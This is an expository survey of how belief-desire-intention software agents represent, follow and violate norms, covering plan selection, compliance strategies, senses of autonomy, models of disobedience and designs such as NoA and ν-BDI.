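# Do agents that reason about norms keep their autonomy? Following and violating obligations in belief-desire-intention agents

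## Agents that act by plans, and the norms addressed to them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that selects plans based on its beliefs, its goals and the intentions it has already formed. Programmers use such agents to simulate societies and to control robots and software services. In this field, a norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, often with a sanction for breaking it. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) describe the problem of combining the two as keeping a whole system of agents efficient while respecting the autonomy of each. Other agents can rely on an agent that pays its debts and stays out of forbidden files, but if its designer made it unable to do otherwise, it is hard to see what the agent decided.

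Mohajeri Parizi (2024) argues in the Amsterdam doctoral thesis *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* that an agent can take account of norms without losing autonomy. Roughly, the reason is that the agent follows or violates obligations through the same kind of plans that already guide its other actions. How convincing this is depends on what autonomy means and, before that, on how a BDI agent chooses its actions.

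### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The BDI model comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that practical reasoning, the reasoning that ends in action, consists in weighing conflicting considerations in the light of what one believes, desires and values. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* divides this reasoning into deliberation, which settles what state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how. In software, the second step usually means choosing from a set of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. As Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, working out a plan from first principles takes too much computation for a program that must react in real time. The Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, the ancestor of many BDI platforms, therefore used plans prepared at design time.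 Any claim about a BDI agent's autonomy has to take into account that the agent normally chooses among courses of action somebody has already written down.

Belief, desire and intention are technical terms here. Rao (1996), who introduced the agent language AgentSpeak, observed that working systems tended to treat all three as data structures. Beliefs are the facts in the agent's store, the belief base, and some of them may be false. Desires are states of affairs the agent would like to bring about. In a running program they mostly appear as goals, which are desires the agent has adopted for pursuit. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to and begun to carry out. AgentSpeak stores each intention as a stack of partly executed plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top.

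Plans throughout the BDI tradition have three parts, according to Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. The triggering event determines when the agent considers the plan. The context condition must hold according to the agent's beliefs before the agent may use the plan. The body lists the steps, each an action or a further goal. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows concerts. Its first plan is triggered when the agent comes to believe that artist A will play at venue V. The context condition is that the agent likes A, and the body is the single goal of booking tickets. That goal triggers a second plan, whose context condition is that the telephone is not busy. The steps in its body are looking up the venue's number, calling it, going through the booking and choosing seats.

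The first of these plans responds to a change of belief and the second to a goal. Bordini and colleagues see a weakness in the first kind. When an agent makes tea because it has come to believe it is thirsty, for example, only the designer knows the plan's purpose, and the resulting intention has no explicit goal. A notice that the agent owes money also changes its beliefs, so the agent can pay a debt without any goal in its program that explains why.

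### One turn of the decision cycle

Suppose the concert agent perceives a poster. The perception adds a belief to the agent's belief base, and this creates an event. The agent then runs its decision cycle, the loop in which a BDI agent takes an event, finds plans for it, selects one and executes it.

Several events may be waiting, so the agent first picks one of them. Next it collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. Matching also fills in the variables: A becomes this artist and V this hall. For a plan library *ps* and an event *te*, Vieira and colleagues define

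RelPlans(*ps*, *te*) = { (*p*, θ) : *p* ∈ *ps* and {*te*} ⊨ TrEv(*p*)θ }

Here TrEv(*p*) is the trigger of plan *p*, θ is the set of values that the match puts in place of the variables, and ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence". From the relevant plans *R* the agent then keeps the applicable ones, whose context condition follows from the belief base *bs*:

AppPlans(*bs*, *R*) = { (*p*, θ′∘θ) : (*p*, θ) ∈ *R* and *bs* ⊨ Ctxt(*p*)θθ′ }

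Ctxt(*p*) is the context condition, and θ′ holds any further values found while testing it. A negated condition succeeds whenever the belief base does not entail the thing negated. "The telephone is not busy" therefore succeeds if the agent knows the line is free, but also if it has no information about the telephone. This matters for norms because a condition of the form "I have no duty to do this" succeeds whenever the agent has no record of the duty.

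If more than one plan is applicable, a selection function chooses one. The chosen plan, with its variables filled in, becomes a new intention or goes on top of an existing one. The agent then picks an intention and executes its next step. If that step is an action, the agent performs it. If it is a subgoal, such as booking the tickets, it becomes a new event, and the agent searches for a plan to achieve it.

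If the search finds no plan, the agent drops the event under the formal definition, but in practice, as Vieira and colleagues note, the platform starts its procedure for failed plans. Mohajeri Parizi's platform, ASC2, keeps these steps but runs them without a single synchronised loop, processing new events and intentions as computing resources become free.

### The order of plans as a hidden priority

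This cycle leaves very little open. The largest gap is the choice among applicable plans, for which AgentSpeak prescribes no method. Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, report that platforms commonly rank plans in the order the programmer wrote them. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool give the selection function's default as first-in first-out, which amounts to much the same thing, since the agent runs the first applicable plan.

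Padgham and Singh illustrate the effect with an agent that has to book transport to a conference. It has three plans, in this order: fly, if an airline serves the route; take the train, if both cities have a station; take the bus, with no condition. If flight and train are both possible, the agent flies, because that plan comes first in the file. If the flight booking fails, the agent normally checks its plans again and tries the train.

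Suppose the designer decides that the train is better for journeys under 500 kilometres. The order in which the plans are written cannot express this preference, because it is the same for every journey. Padgham and Singh report that programmers often work around this by making the fly plan apply only to journeys over 500 kilometres. This treats a preference between plans as a limit on which plans are possible. The agent takes the train on short trips, as intended, but if the train is full it cannot fall back on a flight, because the fly plan does not apply to short trips.

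Platforms do let programmers replace the default with their own selection function, which can encode any reasoning. Padgham and Singh object that the reasoning is then in procedural code, where neither users nor other programs can easily inspect it. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, make a similar point about the default itself, where the ranking is hard-coded and the program doesn't record the reasons for it. This is a nuisance when the agent is choosing transport, but it is more serious when one plan keeps an obligation and the other breaks it. Whenever both are applicable, the agent will follow whichever plan its programmer wrote first.

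### Norms and the possibility of breaking them

The basic vocabulary of norms is called deontic, from the Greek for what is binding. An obligation requires an agent to do something, a prohibition requires it to refrain, and a permission leaves it free to act. A sanction is a consequence that somebody attaches to the agent's conduct, usually a penalty for breach, though some authors count rewards as well. Norms also shape what other agents expect. The sociologist Jack Gibbs's 1965 account of norms includes a shared judgement of how people ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and reactions such as punishment. Boella and colleagues and Mohajeri Parizi both adopt this account.

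Besides these regulative norms, there are constitutive norms, which make one thing count as another. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as a bid. Obligations often depend on constitutive norms. Before anyone can owe a price, some message or gesture has to count as accepting an offer.

A norm is a general rule, such as "Whoever accepts an offer must pay the price." To act on it, an agent needs a normative conclusion about the particular case, such as "This buyer now has a duty to pay," which follows from the norm together with the facts of the case.

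A designer could instead write the rule into the agent's behaviour, so that the buyer pays because its code allows nothing else. Mohajeri Parizi considers this the most efficient method for fixed internal policies, but the least scalable and maintainable, since every change in the rules requires a change in the program. Real norms do change, and they come from several sources that may contradict one another. Boella and colleagues add that obligations and prohibitions can at a pinch be represented as constraints on behaviour, but it is unclear what constraint would represent a permission, since a permission excludes nothing. Their definition of a normative multi-agent system, which Mohajeri Parizi adopts, therefore requires explicit norms and agents that can decide whether to follow them. The second requirement depends on the first, because an agent can hardly weigh a rule it cannot look up.

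The second requirement is more surprising, because a designer who wants a rule kept has good reason to make breaking it impossible. Researchers call this regimentation. In a market, for example, the trading platform might hold the buyer's money and transfer it on acceptance, so the buyer cannot fail to pay. The alternative is enforcement, where agents can still break the rule, but someone watches for violations and imposes consequences. In Mohajeri Parizi's example, a market authority warns a buyer who refuses to pay and bans the buyer from the market if the refusal continues.

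Regimentation works well for simple rules that do not conflict, such as who may open which file, and nobody has to catch offenders. It works less well when the designer does not control every participant. An open market includes people and programs written by strangers, and some of them will not comply. Boella and colleagues quote an older complaint by Meyer and Wieringa that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen if it occurs anyway. A penalty clause does this, because it is an obligation that takes effect only when somebody has broken another one. Regimentation also causes problems when norms conflict. If one norm requires an act and another forbids it, an agent for which both are hard constraints has no admissible move, while an agent that can violate one of them can still act.

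Enforcement requires somebody to notice the breach. Some architectures assume that enforcers see every action and message in the system, which Mohajeri Parizi thinks is unrealistic. In his model of a data market, each participant monitors only the duties that others owe to it. A designer can also combine enforcement with regimentation, for example by regimenting access to files and enforcing payment for them.

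### A sale and five responses to a duty

Mohajeri Parizi's running example is a sale. A buyer needs a certain book, considers 5 a fair price and has 10 to spend. A seller offers the book for 5. The buyer checks that it needs the book, that the price is no higher than it thinks fair and that it can afford it, then sends an acceptance, which the seller acknowledges. The acceptance creates two duties: the buyer must pay the seller 5, and the seller must deliver the book to the buyer. They may perform these duties in either order, and each duty ends when it is performed. Each duty also has a claimant, the party who can expect the money or the book. In the thesis, a separate program called the buyer's normative advisor derives these conclusions and notifies the buyer.

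The basic version of the example has no condition under which either duty counts as violated, so a buyer that never pays still owes payment. Mohajeri Parizi points out that a designer can add such a condition, for instance a time limit. If payment is due within a week, the buyer may respond to its duty in at least five ways.

- Complying is doing what the obligation requires: the buyer transfers 5 to the seller within the week.
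- Violating knowingly is acting against the obligation after taking it into account: the buyer registers the debt, prefers to spend the money on something else, and lets the week run out.
- Violating unawares is breaching an obligation without having concluded that it applies: the seller's acknowledgement gets lost, so the buyer has no record of a sale and pays nothing.
- Ignoring the notice is receiving word of the obligation and doing nothing with it: the message about the debt arrives, and the buyer has no plan that responds to such messages.
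- Evading the obligation is getting out of its reach without performing it: the buyer leaves the market, whose rules bind only members, before the week is up.

Four of these cases look alike to the seller, since no money arrives. They differ in what information reached the buyer and how the buyer used it. In the case of the lost acknowledgement, the seller's records show an overdue payment and the buyer's show no sale, though each agent reasoned correctly from the information it had. Agents that adopt the same norms can thus reach different conclusions about who owes what, because they have observed different things. Mohajeri Parizi regards this feature as desirable, especially for social simulation.

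Ignoring a notice is different from knowingly violating a duty, though the two are easy to confuse. Mohajeri Parizi separates the capacity to process or ignore normative events from the capacity to follow or violate normative conclusions. A buyer that discards the notice may still meet the duty by accident, because it pays every invoice at the end of the week. If a buyer discards the notice and never pays, its decision cycle included no choice to violate the duty, at least if the cause is that its programmer forgot to write a plan for debts.

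A buyer that turns out to be short of money has options other than evasion. Mohajeri Parizi mentions returning the book, borrowing, and getting another agent to pay. A buyer that borrows and then pays has complied. Returning the book or having a third party settle releases the buyer only if the market's norms provide for it, and he notes that such alternatives would require additions to the agents, the norms or both. A buyer that leaves without paying relies only on the limits of the market's jurisdiction. The market authority's heaviest sanction is a ban, which has little effect on an agent that has already left.

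## What autonomy means for an agent with norms

Researchers who work on agents and norms use "autonomy" in at least four senses, and an agent can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. For example, a buyer that chooses not to pay within the week it was given has made its own decision, while one that pays because its code permits nothing else seems to have made none. Yet both may run for months without human intervention, which is enough for autonomy on some definitions.

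### Four senses of the word

The least demanding sense of autonomy is operational independence, which means that an agent runs without direct intervention by people or other programs and has some control over its actions and internal state. Boella and colleagues take this definition from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and note that it concerns only the non-social side of autonomy. An agent loses operational independence when someone else must approve its steps or can change its memory while it runs. For example, a buyer lacks it if its owner must confirm every purchase or if the market's software can give it an intention to pay. A buyer with only one plan for each event is still operationally independent.

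Some agent models let the agent choose its plan once it has a goal. The AgentSpeak decision cycle provides about this much autonomy. In *Social Power and Norms*, López y López (2003) also requires an autonomous agent to have its own goals and to choose between them by its own preferences.

Motivational autonomy is the capacity to generate goals from one's own motivations. López y López adopts the account of Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who define a motivation as a desire or preference that can lead an agent to create or adopt goals and that affects how it pursues them. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state of affairs that the agent could bring about. Its strength changes with the situation. For example, a buyer may have a motivation to keep learning. When the buyer has nothing left to read, this motivation grows stronger, and once it passes a threshold, the buyer generates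 the goal of acquiring a book. If the motivation weakens again, the buyer drops the goal. When goals compete, the buyer pursues those with the strongest motivation.

A purchasing program that buys whatever appears on a list lacks motivational autonomy, even if it is good at finding the best price. Even an agent that has motivations normally gets them from its designer, so they are its own only in the sense that it holds them and uses them to decide. These motivations don't have to be selfish. López y López warns against confusing autonomy with a lack of sociability, since an agent may well prefer to help others.

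Norm autonomy is an agent's capacity to decide for itself which norms to adopt and whether to comply with them. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Frank Dignum and Harko Verhagen developed this idea around 2000. An agent has no norm autonomy if norms enter its program without its decision and it must then act on them. It has partial autonomy if it can decide only whether to comply, for example in a market that imposes its rules on all members but leaves them able to break the rules. According to Boella and colleagues, Verhagen calls agents norm autonomous when their norms emerge among the agents themselves, rather than coming from a designer or from an institution that imposes them on entry.

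The remaining sense of autonomy is freedom from excess restriction, meaning restriction beyond what the norms require. Some designers of BDI agents use it to criticise mechanisms that interfere too much with an agent's choice of plans. Suppose a norm forbids paying by card on Sundays, and the software enforces it by deleting the buyer's card-payment plan. The buyer then cannot pay by card on Monday either, although no norm forbids it. This sense describes the mechanism more than the agent. An agent that can never break a norm still has full freedom from excess restriction if the mechanism blocks only what the norms forbid.

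### Accepting a norm and complying with it

An agent with norm autonomy decides whether to accept that a norm applies to it, and then whether to obey it. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous agents with norms*, divided the norms around an agent into three levels: private, contract and convention. He used speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions, to model how some norms arise. The buyer's debt is an example, since sending an acceptance creates it. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Normative Agents*, described an architecture in which agents communicate norms, adopt them and then use them as meta-goals, which are goals about their own reasoning. A norm can therefore influence which goals and plans an agent generates and selects. Castelfranchi and colleagues argued that such agents are useful partly because they can violate norms intelligently.

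According to López y López, earlier work on how agents decide whether to adopt a norm mostly listed grounds for refusal, such as the issuer having no authority or issuing the norm in its own personal interest. She considers these grounds too narrow, because employees adopt a firm's rules although the owner made them for profit, and gang members follow their leader's orders although the leader does not share the loot equally. In her model, an agent adopts a norm if the norm applies to the agent, the agent has not already adopted it, and the issuer has power over the agent that the issuer can exert in the situation. That power can come from legal authority, the ability to offer something in exchange, a past favour that calls for a return, or the ability to threaten the agent's goals.

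An agent that joins a society takes on many norms at once. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, let it join only if

imp(*M*, benefit(*G*, *C*)) ≥ imp(*M*, hinder(*G*, *R*))

Here *M* is the agent's set of motivations, *G* is its set of goals, *C* is what the society would contribute to those goals, and *R* is the responsibilities that membership would bring. The functions benefit and hinder pick out the goals in *G* that would be helped or hindered, and imp assigns a number to the importance of a set of goals, given the motivations. The buyer joins the market if the goals that membership helps are at least as important to it as the goals that the market's duties hinder.

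An agent that joins a society adopts all of the society's norms that apply to it, so it must accept or refuse them all together. López y López and her colleagues add that the agent may still not comply, because its motivations may lead it to drop a norm later. Leaving can be harder than joining. An agent that joins a credit bureau to borrow money cannot leave until it has repaid the loan. A rule like this would have stopped the buyer from leaving the market with its debt unpaid.

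### Motives and strategies for compliance

*Constraining autonomy through norms* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2002) examines an agent's decision to comply with norms. It analyses the motives an agent might have for complying, formalises a set of strategies and simulates their effects on individual agents and on societies. López y López's 2003 thesis sets out nine strategies in full.

In the thesis, each norm specifies whom it binds, whom it benefits, when it applies, what exceptions it has and which goals it requires (normative goals). It may also carry punishments and rewards, which influence a decision only if they affect something the agent wants. For example, a mother's promise of spinach pie for a tidy room won't motivate a child who dislikes spinach. A norm conflicts with the agent's goals if meeting the norm's requirements would hinder any of those goals. The agent decides whether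 to intend or reject each norm in force.

| Strategy | The agent complies if | What the strategy leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | the norm applies | Nothing |
| Rebellious | never | Nothing |
| Fearful | the norm carries any punishment, even a harmless one | Nothing, since the norm's content settles the matter |
| Greedy | the norm carries any reward, even a useless one | Nothing, for the same reason |
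| Pressured | the punishment would hinder its goals, and would hinder more important ones than compliance would | Weighing its own goals against the punishment |
| Opportunistic | the reward would benefit its goals, and would benefit more important ones than compliance would hinder | Weighing its own goals against the reward |
| Simple imitation | another agent under the same norm has complied | Almost nothing, since other agents set the example |
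| Reasoned imitation | it has seen others rewarded for complying and punished for violating | Judging whether enforcement is real |
| Reciprocation | those who would benefit have complied with norms that benefited it | Judging how others have treated it |

Suppose the buyer follows the pressured strategy, has 10, owes 5 and also wants a concert ticket that costs 8. If it pays its debt, it cannot afford the ticket, but if it doesn't pay, the market bans it and it can buy no more books there. If the ticket has importance 4 and future books have importance 7, the buyer pays, because the punishment would block a more important goal than compliance would. If it has nearly finished its reading and the importance of future books drops to 2, it rejects the norm and buys the ticket.

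After deciding, the agent revises its goals:

*G*′ = (*G* ∪ *N*) \ (*H* ∪ *B* ∪ *P*)

The agent adds *N*, the goals that the intended norms require. It removes *H*, the goals those requirements hinder; *B*, the goals that rewards will achieve for it; and *P*, the goals that punishments for the rejected norms will hinder. Therefore, even before anyone has banned it, the buyer that chooses the ticket gives up its goal of buying more books there. López y López assumes for simplicity that punishments and rewards always follow, so a pressured agent never expects to escape punishment for a violation.

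The strategies differ in how much they let the agent decide. Under the four simple ones, the agent's goals never affect its decision. Simple imitation is poorly defined, because the agent may comply if some other agent has complied and may reject the norm if some other agent has violated it, and in most societies both will be true. López y López mentions following the majority as a refinement. Only the pressured and opportunistic strategies make the decision depend on how much the agent's own goals matter to it. A designer can also combine strategies, for example by making an agent social towards norms that do not conflict with its goals and rebellious towards those that do.

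None of the nine gives an obligation its own weight against the agent's goals. A social agent puts an obligation ahead of every goal. A pressured agent considers only the punishment, and if the punishment is harmless, it rejects even a norm that conflicts with none of its goals. A pressured buyer with plenty of money would not pay the bookseller if nobody could hurt it for refusing.

### Do norms reduce autonomy or increase it?

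Many authors treat norms as restrictions. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, describe them as constraints on agents' potential excesses. In a 2006 article on their framework for norms, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno write that norms have long served "to limit human autonomy" so that self-interested people who do not trust one another can live together. A contribution to a 1999 AAAI symposium on agents with adjustable autonomy argued instead that norms increase an agent's autonomy by making it feasible to build accurate and consistent models of other agents.

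The two sides mean different things by autonomy. Those who call norms restrictions mean an agent's freedom to act on its own goals, which is close to motivational autonomy. The 1999 argument makes most sense as a claim about operational independence, that an agent needs less supervision when it can predict what others will do. Both sides can be right about the same sale. The duty to pay takes away 5 that the buyer could have spent elsewhere, but the seller's duty to deliver lets the buyer pay first without asking its owner whether the seller is honest.

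The benefit depends on the other agents mostly complying. If each of them decides each time whether to obey, the buyer can predict their behavior less reliably from a norm, so one agent's norm autonomy can reduce the predictability that another relies on.

A norm can also narrow an agent's options without taking the decision away from it. The 2002 paper has "constraining autonomy" in its title, yet it says that an agent's motivations, "and therefore its autonomy", play an important role in compliance. Constraining autonomy is compatible with that role if the constraint works through the agent's reasons. A penalty makes keeping the money less attractive, but the buyer still chooses. Under central control, somebody else makes the choice, and Boella and colleagues report Verhagen's view that such control gravely endangers an agent's autonomy.

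### Four difficult cases

An agent that cannot violate a norm has no norm autonomy over compliance. If the buyer's own code makes it pay, the buyer keeps its operational independence, because nobody intervenes. If the market holds the money and transfers it, the buyer loses control of that one action. In both cases, the buyer may still have had a choice about joining the market. López y López illustrates the drawback of being unable to violate a norm with a robotic lawnmower that is under a norm to avoid lakes. If the mower can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake, it hits the child because it cannot break the norm.

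Suppose the buyer flips a coin to determine whether it pays each debt. It can violate its obligations, nobody interferes with it, and no mechanism restricts it more than the norms require. But its goals, the penalty and the seller's claim have no effect on what it does. If norm autonomy is a capacity to decide, this buyer lacks it, even though it often violates norms. Being able to violate norms is therefore necessary for norm autonomy over compliance, but not sufficient.

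An agent that deliberates and always complies looks from outside exactly like one with the social strategy. They differ in how they would act in other circumstances. If the buyer would have kept its money given a lower penalty or a more urgent goal, its perfect record results from its decisions. The case is harder if the buyer deliberates but gives its duties so much weight that no goal could ever prevail. One could argue that its deliberation makes no difference, or that it simply has a very strong motivation to honour its duties. López y López describes social agents in the second way, as agents whose social responsibility matters more to them than any personal goal. On that reading the buyer keeps its motivational autonomy. Whether it has norm autonomy depends on whether a firm commitment counts as a decision, which the definitions do not settle.

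Finally, there is the agent that complies only from fear of sanctions. An agent with the fearful strategy reacts to the mere presence of a punishment and decides very little. The pressured agent compares what it stands to lose on each side, so it has both motivational and norm autonomy as these authors define them. Many people would nevertheless hesitate to call someone autonomous who pays only under threat. The definitions cannot register this worry, because López y López counts a threat among the reasons for which an agent may autonomously adopt a norm. They ask whether the agent decides by its own preferences, not whether the options in front of it are fair. (Philosophers such as Robert Paul Wolff and Joseph Raz disagree even about whether accepting an authority's commands is compatible with autonomy.)

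### Disobedience with and without reasons

The coin-flipper shows that counting violations will not identify agents that decide for themselves. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates disobedience, which it defines as intentional (that is, knowing) norm violation, from breaches by agents that did not know there was a norm to consider.

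They then separate four types of disobedience by the arguments the agent can offer, its attitude to publicity and sanctions, and what it expects to happen. A driverless taxi that speeds along an empty road to arrive sooner commits direct disobedience. It hopes to escape notice or finds the fine worth paying. The same taxi with a passenger in a medical emergency claims an exception, can justify its speed and expects no fine. Activists who post banned images of breasts to promote cancer self-examination engage in civil disobedience. They act openly, accept being banned and want the platform to change its rule. In trolling, the violator offers no argument and wants the sanction, as when a car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to see that fines mean nothing to the rich.

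Having a reason is different from having a justification. The taxi on the empty road has a reason, to save time, but no justification that should spare it a fine. An agent can exercise its norm autonomy and still behave badly. The trolling car is different because the reasons belong to its owner. If the car just follows a rule to drive above the limit, it resembles López y López's rebellious agent, and its disobedience is evidence of its owner's motivations but not of its own.

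Slavkovik and colleagues also model how an agent might reason its way to disobedience. They adapt a theory of reasons by the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which a consideration can do two separate jobs. It can support choosing option *a* over option *b*, and it can count against choosing *b* over *a*. Adding up the considerations gives a justifying weight JW(*a* ∥ *b*) for the first job and a requiring weight RW(*a* ∥ *b*) for the second. Then

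*a* is acceptable against *b* if JW(*a* ∥ *b*) ≥ RW(*b* ∥ *a*)

*a* is decisive against *b* if RW(*a* ∥ *b*) > JW(*b* ∥ *a*)

Put together, the definitions make *a* decisive against *b* exactly when *b* is not acceptable against *a*.

In their worked example, an agent considers whether to post the banned health images as open protest. Public health, the prospect of reform and the integrity of an open stand favour protest over obedience, with a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5. Sanctions and the value of stable norms favour obedience, with a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight is at least the requiring weight for obedience (8 ≥ 3), and decisive because its requiring weight exceeds the justifying weight for obedience (5 > 4). Protest also passes both tests against posting the images quietly, by 6 to 4 for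 acceptability and 4 to 3 for decisiveness.

If the agent gave stable norms just one more point of justifying weight, obedience would have 5, and protest would no longer be decisive against it. Both options would then be acceptable, and the agent would choose between them using a third weight, which ranks acceptable options by choiceworthiness. The weights are illustrative, and Slavkovik and colleagues did not implement the model because they thought a toy system would teach them no more than conceptual analysis. Unlike the coin-flipper, this agent would have chosen differently with different weights, and it could tell the platform why it posted the images.

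The institution that enforces the norms sees much less of this. In the design that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, it establishes whether a breach occurred, classifies the breach using the evidence and any arguments the agent offers, and then responds. It waives the sanction for a justified exception, and it records civil disobedience as a possible sign that the rule needs changing. Any breach that fits no other type counts as direct disobedience. This category therefore includes both the taxi that weighed the fine against the time saved and the coin-flipper, if the coin-flipper offers no argument and does not seem to be provoking anyone. It would also include a buyer whose programmer forgot to write a plan for debts, even though the buyer never decided to disobey, unless it could offer an excuse that the institution accepted.

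## Designs that remove or restrict forbidden plans

The most direct way to make a BDI agent obey a prohibition is to remove the plans that would break it. Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck did this in *Norm-based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (2009), which extends an AgentSpeak interpreter so that the agent edits its own plan library while it runs. In 2015, they and three colleagues criticised such designs for limiting autonomy more than the norms require, and proposed judging each use of a plan separately instead.

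### Adding goals and suppressing plans

Meneguzzi and Luck's agent receives norms as perceptions and can either ignore or accept each one. To follow an obligation, the agent adds a goal and a plan for achieving what the norm requires. To follow a prohibition, it searches its library for plans that would break the norm and suppresses them so that the decision cycle cannot select them. A more recent paper, *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, describes the method in the same two parts. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) explains that the changes to the library depend on when each norm comes into force and when it expires.

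A buyer that accepts the ban on Sunday card payments can therefore use its card plan again on Monday. This avoids the crudest kind of excess restriction.

The remaining problem is that norms in this system can refer only to one instance of a plan or to all its instances. An instance is a plan with its variables filled in, such as paying this seller 5 by card. If the market forbids card payments above 50, the buyer must either suppress its card plan altogether, which also prevents it from using a card for a book that costs 5, or have a separate prohibition for every amount above 50. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this limitation a serious obstacle to wide use of the system.

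The agent's norm autonomy is almost entirely limited to choosing which norms to adopt. It can refuse a norm when it hears of it, but once it has accepted a prohibition, it has no forbidden plan left to choose, however urgent its goals become.

### How NoA checks a new norm

Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman took a different approach in NoA, an architecture for agents that act on norms. Obligations motivate a NoA agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003, *NoA*). The agent's plans are prewritten, like those of a BDI agent, but each one also lists its effects, so the agent can work out whether a new norm is consistent with the norms it already holds.

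Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues (2006), in *Norm Refinement*, define the check for a single plan. Let *T* be the set of actions currently forbidden, *F* the set of forbidden states of affairs and *O* the set of states the agent is obliged to achieve. Then a plan *p* is consistent with the agent's norms if and only if

*p* ∉ *T*, and *F* ∩ effects(*p*) = ∅, and *O* ∩ neg_effects(*p*) = ∅

A plan must not be a forbidden action, bring about a forbidden state, or undo anything the agent is obliged to achieve. The agent applies this check to every plan that would fulfil a given obligation. The obligation is strongly consistent if all of these plans pass, weakly consistent if at least one passes, and inconsistent if none does.

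Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a research institute that has promised to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids the institute to disclose the data or exceed its budget. Two computing services could run the analysis. One is free but requires its users to make their data public, and the other has no such requirement but costs more than the budget. The obligation to deliver the analysis is therefore inconsistent. If the company raises the budget enough, the paid service is permitted and the obligation becomes weakly consistent. If the company also agrees to publication, both services are permitted and the obligation becomes strongly consistent.

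A NoA agent uses the result as information and does not filter out options that would break a norm. Kollingbaum and colleagues call it norm-autonomous because it can decide whether to follow or violate its norms. The parties to a contract can also use the labels to see which clause to renegotiate. NoA's norms can be narrower than whole plans. For example, a prohibition may cover every move of block *a* or only its moves from one particular place.

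The NoA check compares a plan with the agent's norms but not with its other commitments. *Normative rational agents* (Tufiş and Ganascia, 2012) adds a second check for BDI agents, on whether the plan would undo what the agent's current intentions are meant to achieve. If a norm passes both checks, the agent turns it into a desire. If it fails either one, the agent compares the consequences of following the norm with those of its other options, and breaks the norm if following it would be worse.

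### The charge of excess restriction

Meneguzzi and colleagues argue in the 2015 paper that earlier designs interfere with an agent's reasoning and limit its autonomy "more than is required by the norms alone". Their two examples are preventing the agent from adopting parts of its plan library, as in Meneguzzi and Luck's system, and replacing the agent's goals with the fulfilment of norms, for which they cite Kollingbaum and Norman's *Norm Adoption in the NoA Agent Architecture* (2003).

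The objection is convincing against plan suppression. Its strength depends on how many options the agent loses that no norm forbids. In the card example, those options are all the payments of 50 or less.

This objection is weaker against NoA, at least as Kollingbaum and colleagues describe it, because a NoA agent keeps its forbidden options and knows which ones they are. A better objection to NoA concerns motivational autonomy. Tufiş and Ganascia describe the architecture as sets of beliefs, plans and norms, with no desires of the agent's own. Such an agent can refuse an obligation, but it has few goals to weigh against one.

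### Restricting instances instead of plans

The proposed remedy is ν-BDI, pronounced roughly "new BDI", where the Greek letter ν stands for norms. It represents a norm as a requirement with constraints on its variables, a condition that activates it and a condition that ends it. One norm in the authors' flood scenario is

⟨ O deploy(*Z*, *X*) ∘ {*X* + 1 ≤ *Z* ≤ *X* + 3}, high_risk(*X*) ∧ clear(*X*), secured(*X*) ⟩

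O marks an obligation, F marks a prohibition, and ∘ attaches the constraints. Once everyone has left a high-risk area *X*, the agent must send emergency services there from an area *Z* whose number is one to three higher. The obligation lasts until *X* is secure.

This general rule is called an abstract norm. Whenever the agent's beliefs change, the agent looks for values that make the activation condition true but not the expiry condition, and creates a specific norm for each. For example, if area 1 is high-risk and empty, the agent acquires a specific obligation to send help there from area 2, 3 or 4. It deletes this specific norm when area 1 is secure. One abstract norm can thus cover a range of cases that would otherwise each need their own norm.

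The agent then has to find which instances of its plans respect the specific norms. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012), which describes an earlier version of the system, has the agent annotate its plans. The agent attaches an obligation's constraints to every plan step the obligation concerns, and does the same for a prohibition with the constraints negated. For instance, a ban on evacuating people to area 3 becomes the condition that the destination is not 3. If some choice of values meets all the conditions attached to a plan, the agent can carry out the plan with those values without breaking any norm in force. The amount of computation grows with the number of plans times the number of steps in the longest plan times the number of specific norms.

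The 2012 paper negates a list of constraints by negating each one separately. If a prohibition covers areas 3 to 6, this produces the conditions "below 3" and "above 6". The correct condition is "below 3 or above 6". If a programmer instead requires both conditions at once, the agent has no area left, even though the norm leaves most areas open and the system was designed to avoid excess restriction.

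Annotation also considers only the norms in force when the agent selects a plan. The 2015 version replaces annotation with simulation. For each applicable instance, the agent runs through the steps on a copy of its beliefs, updates the specific norms after every step, and counts the norms the instance fulfils and those it violates. The agent can therefore foresee a violation of a norm that only comes into force partway through the plan.

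The agent does not discard instances that violate norms. An agent restricted to compliant instances, the 2012 paper argues, could not take an opportunity worth more than the penalty or carry out a task that requires breaking a norm. ν-BDI therefore gives each instance *p* a score:

utility(*p*) = base(*p*) + *f* · *w*<sub>f</sub> − *v* · *w*<sub>v</sub>

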